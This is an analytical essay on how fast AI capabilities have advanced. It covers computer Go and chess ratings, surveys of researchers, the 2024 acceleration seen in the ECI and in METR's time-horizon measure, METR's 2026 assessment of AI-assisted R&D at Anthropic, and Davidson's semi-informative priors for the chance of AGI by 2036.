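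According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a new search method in 2006 was easy to run on many processors, so Go programs could again benefit from more computing power. But after 2009, the leading program, Zen, improved by close to one rank per year, about the same pace as before. Programmers began to use deep neural networks in late 2014, and large companies were investing heavily by early 2016.

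DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 the following year. The president of the British Go Association called the victory over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage asked how much of that jump came from hardware. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program he knew of. The smallest version used 48 CPUs and one GPU, and was only slightly stronger than the leading programs, Crazy Stone and Zen. A newer experimental version of Zen might have matched that smallest version.

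AlphaGo's rating rose from around 2,200 Elo points for the smallest version to well over 3,000 for the largest. Grace had reported that doubling the hardware of earlier Go programs added roughly 100 points. At that rate, 280 times as many GPUs would add about 800 points, enough to account for most of the difference. srconstantin (2017), in *performance trends in ai*, similarly concluded from DeepMind's figures that exponential growth in hardware produced only linear gains in Elo, or less.

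So most of AlphaGo's lead disappears once its hardware is counted, but probably not all of it. Brundage thought some improvement on equal hardware was likely, though he could not say how much, because no earlier program had run on a comparable machine. He also pointed out that AlphaGo's neural networks beat all existing programs even without the search method those programs relied on. That is strong evidence of better methods, but it may also reflect training compute. Brundage's comparison adjusts only for the hardware AlphaGo used during play, and even the version with one GPU used networks that DeepMind had already trained.

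The timing of AlphaGo's victory was also less surprising than the reaction suggested, because a forecast that assumed no break in the existing trend would have been close. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated it and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. Progress slowed for a while after his forecast and then sped up again shortly before the victory.

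What came next is harder to explain as a continuation of the trend. Thompson and colleagues put AlphaGo's 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, at 5,135 points, against 3,800 for the best human player. At their long-run average for Go of 84 points a year, programs would have taken 16 years to gain that lead. We cannot tell from their data whether the jump was a one-off or the start of faster growth, because the data include no stronger Go program.

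### What researchers said about their own fields

Surveys can cover fields that have no long-running benchmark. In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers which research area they had worked in longest, how long they had worked in it, and whether progress had been faster in the first half of that time, faster in the second half, or about the same in both. About 110 people answered this part of the survey, and 67% said progress was accelerating, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI).

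Respondents compared the first and second halves of their careers, so the dividing date differed from person to person. Someone with 12 years in a field in 2016 would compare the years before and after 2010. Of the 107 people whose answers AI Impacts analysed further, 69 had less than ten years' experience, so their midpoints came after 2011. Most respondents in the more experienced groups also reported acceleration, but only eight people had spent 20 years or more in their field.

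The survey also asked what fraction of the distance to human-level performance each field had covered during the respondent's time in it. AI Impacts extrapolated the answers from 2020 at a constant rate. The median time remaining was 24 years for researchers with less than ten years' experience and 86 years for those with at least ten. AI Impacts suggested that most progress might have happened recently, which would lower the average pace over a long career. But newer researchers may overestimate how much their field has achieved. If the difference reflects a real acceleration, that acceleration came sometime in the decade before 2016.

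The 2023 survey was much larger but provides even less evidence about 2010. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, although most questions went to only some of them. Most of those who answered this question said there had been more progress in the second half of their time in their area than in the first. Their median experience was five years, so a typical respondent was comparing 2021 to 2023 with the two or three years before.

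Such answers may also overstate acceleration. Fast-moving fields attract more newcomers, and a researcher who left a stagnant field would not appear in the survey as working in it. People may also remember recent advances better than old ones.

Between 2012 and 2017, the economist Robin Hanson informally surveyed a more experienced group, asking roughly 15 experts how far their subfield had come towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years and whether progress had sped up. Nine entries in the table in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* include an answer to the second question. Four reported faster progress, two slower progress and three no noticeable change.

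All three people who answered "no change" did so in 2012, and all four reports of acceleration date from 2014 or later. This fits an acceleration in the mid-2010s better than one in 2010, but the answers covered different subfields, and nine answers are too few to establish a date. The people who saw acceleration worked on robotics, language and large-scale data analysis. An expert on early human vision processing reported a slowdown in 2014, two years after AlexNet.

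Grace and colleagues also asked researchers to imagine that only half as much of each input had been available over the previous decade. Respondents thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, but they also expected large effects from less funding, less data, less research effort and weaker algorithms. The estimated effects were fairly similar across the five inputs, so most researchers apparently did not regard cheap computing as the main cause of progress. However, surprisingly many answered 0% or 100%, so Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question.

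### The records compared

| Series | Before the break | After the break | Date and kind of break | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet error, 2010–2016 | Falls about 8% a year | Probably falls more than 25% a year | 2012, probably slope | Moderate: only one earlier interval |
| Conversational speech errors, to 2016 | Reported plateau at 20–50% | Human level on some measures by 2016 | By 2016, kind unknown | Weak: expert accounts, not a continuous series |
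| Chess ratings, 1957–2021 | About 38–50 Elo points a year | About 30–50 a year after the jump | 2008, level | Strong for the jump, partly due to hardware |
| Go ratings, 1970s–2017 | About one stone a year | 1,335 Elo points above the best human by 2017 | 2015–2017, level or slope | Strong for a jump, much of it due to hardware |
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | No separate rate | 67% report faster progress | Differs for each respondent | Weak on the date |
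| Hanson's survey, 2012–2017 | No separate rate | Four of nine answers report faster progress | Possibly mid-2010s | Very weak: nine answers |

These records suggest that progress sped up in particular fields at different dates, not across all fields in 2010. Deep learning is probably the common factor in the changes in vision, speech and Go, but it reached those fields at different times. Average progress across the three would therefore have sped up gradually over several years, even if progress in each field had changed abruptly.

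The rise in training compute was much less staggered across fields. After 2009, compute grew at least as fast in language as in vision, yet around 2013, a year after AlexNet's success, Davis still saw steadily diminishing returns in language. The compute figures alone would have given a forecaster no reason to expect vision to improve first.

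## The capability acceleration of 2024

General AI capability began to improve faster in 2024, although training compute kept growing at about its old rate. This is the reverse of the mismatch around 2010. The evidence comes mainly from the ECI and METR's time horizon, which cover only recent models. The faster pace lasted at least until mid-2026 and has probably risen further since then on tasks that computers can grade.

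### How the two measures work

Models released years apart have rarely taken the same tests, so the ECI estimates the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Its S-curve has the form

score = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, a is its slope and σ is the logistic function. With a = 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

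Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 50% on a hard one, and neither was tested on the other's benchmark. A third model was tested on both and scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. This means the hard benchmark is two units harder, so B is two units above A. Real scores never fit together this neatly, so the method estimates the model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best fit all the scores at once. The final scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

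The method requires models that share benchmarks, and these quickly become scarce further back in time. The standard index excludes models released before 2023. To study acceleration, Epoch AI also accepted older models with as few as three benchmark scores, but this added only two models from 2019 and 2020, so the analysis starts in December 2021. Programs from 2010 mostly did one narrow job and were not scored on any of these benchmarks.

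METR's time horizon series starts with GPT-2, released in November 2019, which could complete tasks of about two seconds. GPT-4 reached about five minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours in November 2025, though the interval for that estimate runs from under two hours to 20 hours. An image classifier from 2010 could not attempt these tasks, so the time horizon can't measure progress in the earlier period either.

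### The break in April 2024

Epoch AI tested for a break in the trend using the 17 record-setting models among 149 released up to December 2025. The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the line with a break had a better BIC than a straight line about 80% of the time.

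Progress was very uneven within the earlier period. The best score rose by about 22 points in the 15 months between DeepMind's Gopher (December 2021) and GPT-4 (March 2023), then by less than one point in the following year. Much of the contrast with the later period therefore comes from a single flat year, in which other developers were catching up with GPT-4. On these figures, 2024 could be a return to an earlier fast pace. But Gopher's score could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 110, so it is unclear how fast that pace was.

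A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to 1 September 2026, separates models that reason step by step before answering from those that do not. The best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the best other models by 6. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their trend line was almost five points above that of the other models, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The data therefore fit a sudden jump in capability as well as a faster rate of improvement.

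This jump helps explain the April date. The two lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before anyone could use a reasoning model. If the series really jumped, a fit that forces its two lines to meet, like the one in the first analysis, tends to put the bend too early.

Reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because non-reasoning models also began to improve faster during 2024. The best score among models that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning rose by only 0.3 points in the nearly one year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11 points in the following year. Developers may have been using some of the same new training methods on both kinds of model.

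METR's series also accelerated. Epoch AI found that it sped up by 40% in October 2024, more than six months later than the date in the LessWrong post on the same trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the 2026 version of METR's benchmark, reports a larger change, from growth of about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year, which doubles the growth rate in orders of magnitude. METR had added longer tasks to the new version and removed some flawed ones, so the size of the acceleration depends partly on which tasks the benchmark contains.

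### Eight curves and four measures

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested whether the acceleration appeared on more than one measure and whether a bend in the trend fit the data better than other shapes.

| Measure | What it tests | First forecast uses data up to | Faster progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks combined | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, on a log scale | Tasks timed on skilled people | January 2024 | Yes |
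| Combined Math Index | Several mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Writing working code in five attempts | January 2025 | No |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a third was a line that could bend once. The other five curved upwards, ranging from one that accelerated very gradually to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

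The study compared these curves by how well they forecast. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted every curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured each curve's errors on later scores. It then repeated the process through the rest of the data, adding one observation each time. The main comparison used the errors over the six months after each cutoff. A flexible curve does not score better for following random scatter in old scores, because only errors on later scores count.

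More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Epoch AI therefore repeated the tests with the data arranged in four ways, including one with straight lines between successive records, and its main conclusions did not change.

Across the three measures that accelerated, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The test can't completely remove hindsight, because nobody fitting curves in June 2024 would have thought of a separate line for reasoning models, which did not yet exist.

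Several of the upward curves forecast almost as well, so the study's results do not show whether progress had moved to a new steady rate or was still accelerating. This matters for forecasts because steady progress adds the same number of points every year, while accelerating progress adds more each year. Scores up to June 2026 favour a steady rate, as Epoch AI found that a straight line fit the scores of the 13 record-setting reasoning models well.

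The acceleration may also not extend to all capabilities. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics problems, where a computer can check the answers, and developers have deliberately trained models on such problems. WeirdML V2 also tests programming, but it gives models no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working without them. If that is right, progress sped up where developers aimed their training, and models may have improved more slowly at tasks that are hard to grade. WeirdML V2 has too little early data to settle this.

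### What changed among the inputs

No matching break in training compute is known. The test of notable models described earlier ended in May 2024, only a month after the estimated break in the ECI, so it was very unlikely to detect one. But estimates for individual models show no surge. Compute grew by a factor of 3.9 a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, no faster than the trend since 2010.

The time horizon data collected by Epoch AI include compute estimates for three generations of OpenAI models:

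| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 hours |

From GPT-3 to GPT-4, compute rose 68-fold and the time horizon 36-fold. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, compute rose about threefold, but the time horizon rose 26-fold. GPT-5's compute is uncertain by a factor of three either way, but the contrast holds across that range. Grok 4 used about eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and had a slightly shorter time horizon. Better algorithms helped in both periods, but something besides training compute must have contributed more after GPT-4.

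Reinforcement learning is one possible cause of the acceleration. Most training compute goes into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, all training after pre-training used about 4% as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI's rough guesses, based on limited public information, are that reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as pre-training for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and between 10% and 100% as much for Grok 4.

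An input this small can grow very fast without much effect on the total. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pre-training and one on reinforcement learning. Raising reinforcement learning tenfold, to 10 units, increases the total by only 9%. A second tenfold rise, to 100 units, brings the total to 200, still less than twice the original. A chart of total training compute would hardly show a change, even though reinforcement learning compute had grown a hundredfold.

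DeepSeek's V3 and R1 come close to a controlled comparison of a model before and after reasoning training. DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and released it 25 days later. The extra training used less than a fifth as much compute as V3's pre-training. According to Epoch AI, V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scored 139.7, a gain equal to about a year of progress at the rate of non-reasoning models. The 90% intervals for the two scores do not overlap.

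But R1 also writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so some of its gain comes from answer-time compute, the computation a model uses each time it responds. Developers rarely publish this amount, but the settings used in benchmark tests give some idea of it. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an allowance of 64,000 tokens of thinking (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), while a model without reasoning begins its answer at once.

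Extra compute at answer time seems to help less once a model already reasons at length. OpenAI sells Pro versions of its models that spend more compute on each answer. In Epoch AI's scores, GPT-5 Pro is 0.3 points ahead of GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 Pro is 3 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which is less than three months' progress at the recent rate. GPT-5.5 Instant, made for quick replies, is 15 points behind GPT-5.5, although the two may differ in other ways.

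Nobody has cleanly separated these causes. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more compute at answer time and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. They also depend on each other, since developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to make good use of a long chain of reasoning.

Training compute is therefore an incomplete measure of the inputs to AI progress. A forecaster who followed only the size of training runs would have expected no change in 2024.

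Some of the speed-up may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. In the example above, the first two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning less than doubled the total, but the next would raise it from 200 units to 1,100. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the overall budget.

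### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By late 2026, the work that AI systems do in AI research had become another important input. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal benchmark results for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 people.

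The central result, based on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, is that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The earlier period began in March 2024, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors). METR was thus measuring a second acceleration, on top of the faster pace that began in 2024.

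METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI assistance alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure from METR's estimates.

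There are several reasons to treat these numbers with caution. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, as Lorica reports, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been greater than the records suggest, which would exaggerate the change. They also mention disagreements within METR's team.

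Outsiders can't check much of METR's work. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster.

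The choice between a level break and a slope break depends largely on unreleased models. On public models alone, thezvi notes, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its previous rate. Adding the internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and makes a single jump much less plausible.

Employees' own estimates are much higher than the measured gain. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Probably, people overestimate how much AI helps them, or their individual tasks were not what limited progress. Otherwise, most of the extra productivity would have been lost before it reached benchmark scores.

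### The pace at the end of 2026

Public scores also suggest that progress sped up in the second half of 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new ECI record of 174. The trend for reasoning models up to June had implied a score of about 168 for early November, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174, so the new record is at the top of that interval.

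The highest score among public models has risen by about 19 points a year since GPT-5, compared with 14 before. Anthropic's best public models sped up more, from about 14 points a year between October 2024 and November 2025 to about 25 a year from then until Fable 5.2. These ratios, roughly 1.4 and 1.7, are close to METR's estimates with and without other companies' models, respectively. However, the calculation depends heavily on one new score, and two endpoints are not enough to tell a jump from a lasting change of pace.

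The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted had not appeared in the ECI by November. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) said that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

The main disagreement is about whether benchmarks reflect ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter time horizons on real research tasks than METR's chart implies. He adds that OpenAI's time horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of that chart predicted.

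He has a strong case about the level. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to the company's *Research acceleration*. That puts their 50% time horizon at around three hours, shorter than the nearly five hours METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's own benchmark 11 months earlier.

His argument about growth is weaker at lower success rates. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, which are twice as long. At that level of reliability, the time horizon on real research work therefore more than doubled in seven months, faster than METR's original long-run trend of one doubling every seven months.

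## What faster input growth alone does to an AGI estimate

Faster growth in training compute raises the chance of AGI within the next decade, even for a forecaster who ignores what AI systems can do. On plausible assumptions, it doubles or triples that chance from a few per cent. Treating 2010 as a fresh start for the field usually raises the chance much less, although people often confuse the two ideas.

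### A forecast from inputs and failures

Davidson's model divides the history of AI research into trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. In the simplest version, a trial is one calendar year of research. The forecaster starts with a range of possible values for that chance and gives more weight to the lower ones after each failure.

The idea comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only how many days it has risen so far. His rule works badly for AGI because it starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and implies a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Even after 64 years of failure, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson kept Laplace's way of learning from failure but assumed a much lower chance of success on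 the first trial.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then after n failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v),

where v is the number of "virtual successes", a measure of how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. Starting from 1/100, a hundred failures lower the chance to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Alan Hajek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed Davidson's work, connected this number to the historical cases behind the initial estimate. If those cases were all about equally difficult, a forecaster can be confident and use a high value, but if they varied widely, a low value makes more sense. Davidson mostly uses 1.

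With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial fails is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). Multiplying the chances of failure over m trials cancels almost every term, which leaves a simple formula:

P(AGI in the next m trials) = m / (N − 1 + n + m).

Davidson's central value for the first-trial probability, the chance of developing AGI in the first year of trying, is 1/300. The 64 years from 1957 to 2020 passed without AGI, and there are 16 more years from 2021 to the end of 2036. The estimated probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%.

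The 64 failures make little difference, since the estimate without them would be 5.1%. Someone who starts at 1/300 expects AGI research to take a median of 299 years to succeed, so several decades of failure are not very surprising. Davidson concludes that failure so far cannot by itself justify an estimate much below 5%. Lower estimates come from assuming from the start that AGI would be extremely hard.

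The first-trial probability matters far more. At 1/50 the estimate for 2036 is 12%, at 1/100 it is 8.9% and at 1/1000 it is 1.5%. To choose a value, Davidson compared AGI with four groups of achievements:

- Ambitious goals of established scientific fields suggested values from 1/3000 to 1/50. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and allowed for the bias in a list that leaves out failures.
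- Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare enough to suggest a value below about 1/130.
- Other ambitious technologies that scientists are now pursuing suggested a ceiling of about 1/100, because applying a higher value to all of them would predict too many breakthroughs.
- Mathematicians solve about one in 170 notable open conjectures each year.

He considers all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. Reviewers suggested other comparisons, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, but he did not work out their implications. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) agrees that the choice of comparisons makes a very large difference. It also misreports his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, which is twelve times too high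 and is actually his estimate for 2036.

### A fresh start and faster trials

The compute surge can enter the formula in two ways. Moving the regime start-time to 2010 reduces n by discarding earlier failures. Counting trials by compute instead of calendar year increases m, because each year now brings more trials.

This illustration uses Davidson's formula but not his inputs for compute. It calculates the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, assuming that nobody has built it by the end of 2026. Each trial is a 0.2 OOM increase in training compute, a typical year's growth before 2010. At the later rate of 0.65 OOM per year, each year contains 3.25 trials.

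| Assumption | Failed trials | Trials to 2036 | N = 100 | N = 300 | N = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in 2010 | 70 | 10 | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Start reset to 2010, one trial a year | 16 | 10 | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| Start in 1956, 3.25 trials a year since 2010 | 106 | 32.5 | 13.7% | 7.4% | 2.9% |
| Start reset and faster trials | 52 | 32.5 | 17.7% | 8.5% | 3.0% |

With N at 300, the reset raises the estimate by only about a sixth, because the 54 discarded failures are few compared with 300. Faster trials nearly triple the estimate. The increase is less than the full factor of 3.25 because faster growth since 2010 also means more failed trials since then.

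A reset matters more when N is small. A forecaster who gave AGI a 1/50 chance in the first year should have learned a lot from 70 years of failure, so discarding most of that evidence raises the estimate from 7.8% to 13.3%. But a reset has a larger effect than faster trials only if N is below 25, which means a first-trial probability above 4%, and Davidson thinks anything above 2% would be hard to justify.

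People who say that AI started afresh in 2010 may believe both that earlier failures are irrelevant and that deep learning is a more promising route to AGI than earlier methods. If so, they should raise the first-trial probability as well as reset the start. Resetting the start and raising that probability from 1/300 to 1/100 gives 8.0% in the table, against 3.1% for the reset alone. Most of the increase therefore comes from a judgement about deep learning, and data on inputs alone give no grounds for that judgement.

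Davidson's late start-time was 2000, not 2010. Around 2000, a computer capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, his colleague's median estimate of the brain's computing power, would for the first time have cost about $1 billion. Starting in 2000 raised his calendar-year estimate from 4.2% to 4.8% with N at 300, and from 8.9% to 12% with N at 100.

### Counting researchers and compute

Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was 4% with calendar-year trials, 8% with trials based on researchers and 15% with trials based on compute.

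When trials are measured by research effort, one trial is a 1% increase in the total years AI researchers have ever worked. The US research workforce grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, so Davidson took that as the normal rate and treated a year of such growth as equal to one calendar-year trial. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, so each year counts as about two and a half normal ones. At that rate, the formula gives a probability of 8%.

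A compute trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. Each tenfold increase contains about 231 trials, whether it starts from 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the steps are so small, the first-trial probability must be far below 1/300.

Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* treats a 20% rise in compute (more exactly 23%, or 0.09 OOM) as equal to one calendar-year trial. His simplest way to derive this figure is to estimate how much compute is worth as much as a given amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed ImageNet performance by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings, while total research effort roughly doubled. Davidson therefore assumed that one doubling of research is worth five doublings of compute.

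That is enough to reproduce his results approximately. He started from the compute that $1 could buy in 1956 and assumed that its price fell by 11 orders of magnitude by 2020, while spending on the largest run rose to GPT-3's $4.6 million. Together these make 17.7 OOM, or about 193 calendar-year trials without AGI. He then assumed that compute would become another hundred times cheaper by 2036 and considered two budgets for the largest run:

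- A budget of $100 million adds 3.3 OOM, or about 37 trials, and the formula gives 7%.
- A budget of $100 billion adds 6.3 OOM, or about 69 trials, and the formula gives 12%, against his 13%.

He also tried three methods based on biology. His lifetime anchor assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in its first 30 years, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor assumes a 50% chance by the time a run matches the computation in all the nervous systems that led to humans, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. It also rules out AGI below 10²¹ FLOP, roughly what a brain uses in two weeks, on the grounds that developers would need at least that much to test and debug an AGI. The third method spreads most of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP.

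| Method | AGI by 2036, $100 million run | AGI by 2036, $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate between research and compute | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | 9% | 16% |
| Evolution anchor | 13% | 22% |
| Even spread over orders of magnitude | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

Davidson's 15% is roughly the average of the estimates under the two budgets. But the evolution anchor and the even spread both start counting at 10²¹ FLOP, which the largest runs passed a few years before he wrote, so they combine faster trials with a very late start. Davidson estimated about 10% before adding the biological methods, and he attributed most of the rise to 15% to the late start. The 10% estimate is therefore the better guide to the effect of faster compute growth alone.

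His overall estimate of 8% combines all three kinds of trial and gives an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible. It is now out of date because it applies from the end of 2020. The estimate fell to 4.6% when he also ruled out AGI before the end of 2025. But spending has grown much faster than he assumed.

### The spending cases and what happened

Davidson considered $100 million a conservative budget for the largest training run by 2036, and used $1 billion in his overall estimate. In July 2025, Grok 4's estimated training cost of $500 million exceeded the conservative figure at least 11 years early and was half the figure in his overall estimate.

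His conservative case implies that the largest training run in 2036 would use about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 already used 5 × 10²⁶. In five years, developers achieved nearly all the growth he had allowed for in 16. The price of compute also fell faster than he expected. Grok 4's developers got about 15 times as much computation per dollar as his figures imply for GPT-3, although some of that difference comes from different ways of estimating cost.

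Growth in both of his cases is slower than during the surge. Growth of 3.3 OOM over 16 years is 0.21 OOM a year, almost exactly the rate before 2010, and the $100 billion case averages only 0.40. A $100 billion run would cost 200 times as much as Grok 4's. Spending on the largest run would take about six years to rise that much at 2.4-fold growth a year, and just over four at 3.5-fold. If budgets can keep growing at those rates, the growth in even his aggressive case is too slow.

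But faster growth also means that more trials have already failed. Counting up to Grok 4, the exchange-rate method gives about 229 failed calendar-year trials. Another ten years of growth at 0.65 OOM a year would add 71, for a 12% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. If compute had grown by 0.2 OOM a year since 1956 and kept growing at that rate, the same calculation would give 4.6%. The surge therefore multiplies the estimate by about 2.6, close to its effect in the earlier illustration.

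The exchange rate between research and compute changes the estimate itself more than it changes the surge's effect on the estimate. The estimate rises from 12% to 20% if a doubling of research is worth only one doubling of compute, and falls to 8% if it is worth ten.

### The argument by premises

A reader can accept that faster growth matters without accepting Davidson's numbers. The underlying argument is:

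1. AGI requires some amount of training compute, and nobody knows how much.
2. The plausible amounts span many orders of magnitude.
3. The largest training runs now cross those orders of magnitude about three times as fast as they did before 2010.
4. Each year therefore carries a larger share of the probability of AGI.

If the 20 OOM between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP evenly share 80% of the probability, each gets 4%, and the other 20% goes to requirements above 10⁴¹. Training runs have covered the first 5.7 OOM without producing AGI, so the probability assigned to those OOM moves to the remaining possibilities, and each OOM ahead gets about 5.2%. Growth of 0.2 OOM a year would then give about a 1% chance of AGI in a year, and growth of 0.65 OOM a year about 3.4%.

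**AGI requires some amount of compute.** This premise is easy to accept if it means only that training AGI would use computation, but the argument also needs it to mean that enough compute would bring AGI within reach. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had, larger training runs with existing methods may bring it no closer.

Davidson justifies compute trials with a simple model of progress,

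dA/dt = δ (dC/dt) A^φ,

where A is the level of AI technology, C is the compute of the largest run so far, δ is a constant and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders further progress. If φ is below 1, the solution makes A proportional to C raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). With φ at 0.5, for example, every 1% increase in compute raises the level of technology by about 2%. If every 1% rise in technology carries the same chance of producing AGI, then so does every 1% rise in compute.

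This derivation assumes that compute drives progress, so it is not evidence that compute does. Davidson calls the assumption an interesting hypothesis and gives it only part of the weight in his overall estimate. He also suggests that later work could define a trial as a combined increase in labour and compute. If the two counted equally in the illustration, and labour had kept growing at its normal rate, each year since 2010 would count as about 2.1 trials instead of 3.25. The estimate for 2036 would then be 5.2%, about halfway between the 2.6% without a surge and the 7.4% with one.

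**The plausible amounts of compute needed for AGI span many orders of magnitude.** Biology does little to narrow the range, since the lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Davidson measures compute by percentage increases for the same reason. If each additional FLOP had the same chance of producing AGI, nearly all the probability would fall within one or two orders of magnitude, and nobody knows enough to justify a range that narrow.

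Without this premise, faster growth might not change the chance of AGI in the next decade at all. Suppose we knew that AGI required 10³⁵ FLOP. Starting from Grok 4, training compute would reach that level in 13 years if it grew by 0.65 OOM a year, and in about 41 years if it grew by 0.2 OOM a year. The surge would bring AGI forward by almost three decades, but the chance of AGI in the next ten years would be zero at either rate.

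The low end of the range has also risen. Grok 4 used 500 times the lifetime anchor's 10²⁴ FLOP and is not AGI, so building AGI with 10²⁴ FLOP would require methods that developers have not yet used.

**Training runs cross the range faster.** This is the best-supported premise, and it holds even after the slowdown around 2018. However, better algorithms also bring a fixed requirement closer, and they did so before 2010. If algorithmic efficiency had improved by 0.4 OOM a year throughout, growth in effective compute would have risen from about 0.6 to 1.05 OOM a year, less than a doubling.

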